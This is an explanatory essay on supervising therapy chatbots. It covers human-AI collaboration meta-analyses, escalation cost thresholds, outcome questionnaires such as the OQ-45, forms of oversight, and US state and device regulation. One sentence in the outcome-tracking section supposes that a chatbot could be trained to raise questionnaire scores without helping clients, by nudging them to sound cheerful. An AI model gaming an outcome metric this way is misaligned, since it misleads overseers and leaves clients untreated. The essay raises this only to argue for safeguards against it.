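The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, outperforming people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from experiments with the same design.

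| Task | People alone | AI alone | People using the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. People did barely better than guessing on the hotel reviews, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

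Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples, but the result closely matches their earlier one from an almost entirely different set of studies.

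These results suggest that if a chatbot is better than therapists at some task, letting therapists change its answers will make the answers worse on average. The evidence is strongest for decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list, which made up about 85% of the results in the 2024 analysis. When the task was to write or make something, people and AI together scored 0.19 standard deviations higher than the better of the two alone, although the difference could have been chance. Writing to a client is closer to this kind of task, so a therapist who edits a chatbot's drafts may do less damage than one who overrules its diagnoses.

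In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The finding still favours giving a therapist separate duties, such as phoning clients in crisis, over having her approve everything the chatbot writes.

Showing a supervisor the AI's answer doesn't necessarily help her see the evidence behind it. In *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024) analysed an experiment in which people judged whether videos were fake. A flickering face was a useful clue that the AI used well and people used badly. Even after seeing the AI's estimate, people relied on that clue much less than the AI did. Guo and colleagues suggest adding explanations, but the evidence on those is mixed: they made no detectable difference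 in the 2024 meta-analysis, while in the 2026 one they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone.

A clinic can use the method that Alur and colleagues developed to check whether its therapists' forecasts add anything to the system's. It could ask the therapists to record a forecast for each client before they see the system's. If their forecasts do add something, the clinic should use them, even if the therapists are less accurate overall. In the X-ray experiments, human judgement added a lot even where several algorithms agreed. Asking a second chatbot to check the first may therefore be a poor substitute for asking a person, since both chatbots can make the same mistake.

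### What an override costs

A useful supervisor can look harmful when judged by accuracy alone. Suppose an AI system sorts 100 conversations into those that need urgent attention and those that don't, and gets 80 right. A reviewer overrides 15 of its answers, correcting 5 errors and introducing 10 new ones. Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. To raise it, she would have to be right in more than half of her overrides.

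But the errors may not be equally serious. Suppose the 5 errors she corrected were missed crises, while the 15 she left and the 10 she introduced were all false alarms. If a missed crisis counts as 50 points and a false alarm as 1, the errors total 265 points before her review and 25 after it. In that case, the service should keep her as a reviewer, even though she made it less accurate.

The same costs determine when to pass a conversation to a person. If $p$ is the chance that a crisis is real, doing nothing has an expected cost of $50p$, and escalating has an expected cost of $1-p$. Escalating is better when:

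$$50p > 1-p, \quad \text{so } p > \frac{1}{51} \approx 2\%$$

Wrongly cancelling a real alert does as much harm as 50 false alarms, so a supervisor is right to escalate a conversation with a 3% chance of being a crisis, even though 97 in 100 such escalations will be false alarms. It would be sensible to let any reviewer raise an alarm alone but require a second person's agreement to cancel one.

The ratio of 50 is only an illustration, and services will disagree about the right number. A false alarm uses up staff time, and it can frighten a client or discourage him from mentioning suicide again. At a ratio of 10, the threshold rises to 1 in 11, or about 9%.

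The number of false alerts a service will accept to catch one real crisis has a large effect on staffing. A service with 100,000 weekly users might have 150 in crisis, which is about the share of ChatGPT users who OpenAI estimates show signs of suicidal planning. If its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, staff will receive about 2,130 alerts a week, of which 135, or about 6%, are real. At 15 minutes per alert, following them all up would occupy about 14 full-time staff. That is worthwhile if the service accepts 50 false alerts per real crisis, but if it accepts only 10, it needs a better detector.

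Dawes, Faust and Meehl agreed in their 1989 *Science* article that some errors are worse than others, but they doubted that clinicians should allow for this informally, case by case. A service can instead decide how bad each error is and set one threshold for everyone. A fixed threshold is easier to check than a reviewer's sense of caution, which may change from day to day.

### Therapists as an early warning system

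Supervision also assumes that therapists can recognise when treatment is going wrong. *Do we know when our clients get worse* reports that therapists often say, "I know when my clients are worse." Hannan, Lambert and colleagues tested that claim in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (2005).

*Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) describes a study in which 20 trainees and 20 experienced professionals made predictions about their clients for three weeks. After every session, they predicted whether the client would finish therapy worse off than at the start. They knew they were competing with a statistical method, and the researchers reminded them that about 8% of clients usually get worse.

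The statistical method used the Outcome Questionnaire-45 (OQ-45), which clients complete in about five minutes before a session. They rate how often they have had each of 45 experiences in the past week, such as feeling blue. The total runs from 0 to 180, with higher scores meaning more distress, and a change of 14 points is unlikely to be due to measurement error. The method compares each client's progress with that of earlier clients who started out similarly distressed, and raises an alert if the client is doing much worse.

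Of 550 clients, 40 got worse. The therapists had predicted this for only three clients and were right about one. A trainee made the correct prediction, and the experienced therapists didn't identify a single client who got worse. The statistical method identified 36 of the 40. (The original abstract puts it at 100% by the end of treatment and 85% by the third session.)

The comparison favoured the questionnaire because the researchers used changes in OQ-45 scores to decide who had got worse, and the therapists couldn't see those scores. Therapists who had seen them would surely have done better. Even so, the therapists predicted only three bad outcomes, though they had spent an hour at a time with these clients and had been told to expect about 44.

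The therapists may also have made fewer errors in total than the questionnaire. They missed 39 clients who got worse and wrongly named two others, so they were right about 93% of the 550. Lambert says 20% to 40% of clients usually go off track by the questionnaire's standard. If it flagged 20% of these clients, it raised 74 false alarms and was right about only 86%. A therapist who thought a client had a 20% chance of getting worse could honestly answer no, and would be right four times in five. For a clinic, though, a false alarm may lead only to a conversation about how therapy is going, so a method that finds 36 of the 40 clients who got worse is much more useful.

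Lambert offers several explanations for what therapists miss, including that clients hide their negative reactions during sessions and that therapists tend to be optimistic about their own work. In a survey he cites, 90% of therapists placed themselves in the top quarter of their profession, and none thought they were below average. A therapist supervising a chatbot might be less optimistic because she wouldn't be judging her own work. But she would see less of the client, who could also hide things from the chatbot.

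### Whether the alerts help

An alert helps only if somebody can act on it. Lambert describes a therapist whose client kept asking his opinion of wedding dresses. He first thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. After an alert, a second questionnaire showed that she lacked support from people around her. This prompted him to reconsider, and he worked out that her parents were trying to talk her out of the wedding. He invited them to a joint session.

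Lambert summarises six studies from his own laboratory. Among clients who triggered an alert, 20.1% got worse when therapists weren't told, compared with 5.5% when therapists got the alert and advice on what to do next. If 20 in every 100 clients trigger an alert, giving therapists the alert and advice would prevent about three clients per 100 from getting worse. Telling therapists that a client was doing well made little difference.

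Those figures probably overstate what another clinic could expect. Most of the studies took place at one university counselling centre, two of the six didn't assign clients randomly, and Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the software. Later trials by other teams mostly found smaller effects. A 2016 Cochrane review found too little evidence to support this kind of monitoring. In *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, de Jong, Colijn and colleagues pooled 58 studies and found a small average benefit, which is still worthwhile given that the monitoring takes five minutes of a client's time.

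Alerts are harder to score once staff act on them. Dawes and colleagues discuss a study in which clinicians seemed to be bad at predicting violence on a psychiatric ward. The clinicians might have been right about some patients and then prevented the violence by taking precautions, but Dawes and colleagues doubt this because nobody had evidence for it. Any service that counts false alarms still faces the problem, because some apparent false alarms will be clients whom the alert helped. Researchers can avoid it by withholding alerts at random, as several of the feedback trials did, though nobody should do this with alerts about suicide.

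A clinic could track outcomes by giving every client the same questionnaire each week, whether a therapist or a chatbot is treating them, and having a person contact anyone who is getting worse. The clinic wouldn't need to know whether the chatbot's replies are warm, or whether a therapist would have written them differently. Nor would people have to recognise good answers that they could not have written themselves.

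Outcome tracking also has gaps. Weekly questionnaires can't catch a crisis that begins and worsens between them. Chatbot users may stop answering when they stop using the app, so the clinic has to treat missing answers as a possible bad sign. The expected rates of progress are based on clients of human therapists, and chatbot users may improve at different rates. A developer could also train a chatbot to improve questionnaire scores without helping anyone, perhaps by encouraging clients to describe their week more cheerfully. The clinic should therefore keep the questionnaire from the developer and sometimes check the scores against an interview.

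### Four ways to supervise

Outcome tracking is one of several ways to supervise a chatbot, and each catches different problems.

| Form of supervision | What a person does | Best at catching | Likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live review | Approves each reply before the client sees it | Openly dangerous replies | Slow decline over weeks |
| Sampled audit | Reads some conversations afterwards | Common faults | Rare failures |
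| Crisis hand-over | Takes over conversations that the system flags | Emergencies it recognises | Emergencies it doesn't |
| Outcome tracking | Contacts clients whose scores worsen | Treatment that isn't working | Sudden crises |

Live review is expensive and may add little, even though it seems the safest option. If a thousand people each sent a chatbot 260 messages, the average in the Therabot trial, and a reviewer spent half a minute on each reply, the review would take about 2,200 hours. Staff in that trial corrected roughly one reply in 2,100, and few people stay alert through that many good replies. In the Stockholm trial of written feedback, the psychologist approved every AI message unchanged. That could mean that all the messages were fine or that the psychologist had stopped paying attention.

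Live review makes more sense when messages are few and the system is new. A therapist who approves one message per client per week can read each one carefully. She may also have information about the client that the system lacks, which is the best reason to let her edit its messages.

Sampled audits cost far less but miss most rare failures. Suppose a chatbot fails seriously once in 10,000 conversations and has a million conversations a month. A random 1% sample contains 10,000 conversations and, on average, one of the 100 failures, with about a 37% chance of containing none. Auditors would find more failures by focusing on conversations that are long, mention self-harm or involve clients whose scores are getting worse. They would still need a smaller random sample to estimate overall rates.

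Crisis hand-over brings in people for things a chatbot can't do, such as calling an ambulance or staying on the phone. It also fits the evidence for dividing the work. Its weakness is that the chatbot, or separate software, has to recognise the crisis first. Schuster distinguishes levels of therapy AI partly by this ability. A mid-level system needs continuous oversight and stops fairly often when something is ambiguous or risky. A system at the next level can estimate its own uncertainty and calls for a person occasionally, for crises, ethical problems and unusual cases. Before moving to occasional supervision, a service should test that ability on conversations that required a person.

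For most services, the best combination is probably outcome tracking for everyone, hand-over to a human in a crisis, and audits that concentrate on the riskiest conversations. No trial has compared this combination with live review, so the evidence for it concerns only its separate parts. It would be more feasible than live review in places with very few therapists, though someone would still have to answer the alerts.

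### What state laws require

In August 2025 Illinois became the first American state to define and regulate the use of AI in psychotherapy. The stated purpose of its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy and to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems.

Szoke, Pridgen and Held, in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Services Under Illinois Public Act 104-0054* (2025), explain what the law allows and prohibits. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and billing. They may also use it to draft session notes, with the client's written consent if it works from a recording or transcript. AI may not make therapeutic decisions by itself, detect emotions or mental states, or communicate with clients to treat them, even if they consent. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

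Under the Illinois law, a chatbot that had outperformed therapists in ten good trials would face the same ban as an untested one. Szoke and colleagues object that the law has no procedure for showing that a tool is safe and effective, and no explicit exemption for research that might show it. A blanket ban is easier to enforce than a standard of evidence. It made some sense when hardly any LLM chatbots had been through a trial, but it makes less sense as trials accumulate.

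The law could also restrict useful supervision. Szoke and colleagues describe software that monitors a session and alerts the therapist when a client's words or voice suggest a risk of self-harm. That might count as detecting a mental state, so a cautious clinic might not use it. But the law permits AI to chart clients' progress from anonymised questionnaire scores if a licensed professional reviews the results. A clinic in Illinois could therefore probably use AI for some outcome tracking, though it would want legal advice before sending alerts about named clients.

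Szoke and colleagues propose a standard that clinical psychologists have used for talking treatments since the 1990s. A treatment counts as well established if at least two independent randomised trials, or equally strong studies of single cases, show that it matches or beats an established treatment. One trial makes it "possibly efficacious". The trials of Therabot and Kai would probably put both in the lower category. The proposal would be better than a permanent ban, though it needs a rule for chatbots that change after their trials.

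Other states have followed Illinois, but published lists differ on how many. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists seven states with bans. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), written for an app company, lists six with laws aimed at AI therapy or mental health chatbots. Both include Illinois, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Ruder adds Colorado and Maine, and Moen adds Utah. The lists don't necessarily conflict, because Moen left out any law whose official text he couldn't read, and a law can regulate these chatbots without banning them.

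A California bill, SB 903, would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice (So, *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026). Under such a rule, a professional would have to approve a chatbot's advice however well the chatbot scored on tests. The override experiments give reason to doubt that live review would improve the advice of a system that really is better than the professional.

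A larger group of laws covers companion chatbots, which people use for company rather than treatment. Moen counts twelve such laws in eleven states. They require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer people in crisis to help. These requirements are a reasonable minimum, but a company can comply by showing that it has the safeguards, even if they don't help users.

States have gone further for children. A New York law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18, and penalties could include shutting the chatbot down (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). In September 2026 California passed a law that requires developers to assess a chatbot's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. The package Newsom signed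 also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The audit is the closest of these requirements to a test of the chatbot itself, but its value will depend on whether auditors examine real conversations or only the company's paperwork.

### Medical device regulators

Medical device rules leave more room for evidence than the Illinois law does, but they apply only to some chatbots. In both the United States and Britain, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat an illness. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would normally qualify, but one sold for general wellbeing may not, even if depressed people use it in the same way. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid medical claims, and regulators may never review the chatbots that most people confide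 in.

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held an advisory meeting on generative AI devices for mental health in November 2025, it had not authorised any. For a new type of treatment device, the FDA normally expects clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks for its intended users. High marks on written cases would not meet that standard, but a good randomised trial might if its participants resembled those users and its comparator was fair.

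In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency issued guidance in February 2025 on which digital mental health products count as medical devices, based on their purpose and how they work. Makers of medical devices need clinical evidence suited to the level of risk. Since June 2025, they have also had stricter duties to monitor their products after sale. For a chatbot, this monitoring should include looking for users whose mental health got worse.

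Both countries' device rules also cover significant changes to a product after approval. Since December 2024, FDA guidance has let the maker of an AI device agree with the agency in advance on a plan for which changes it may make and how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new application for each one. A company that replaced the model behind an approved chatbot outside such a plan would probably have to apply to the FDA again.
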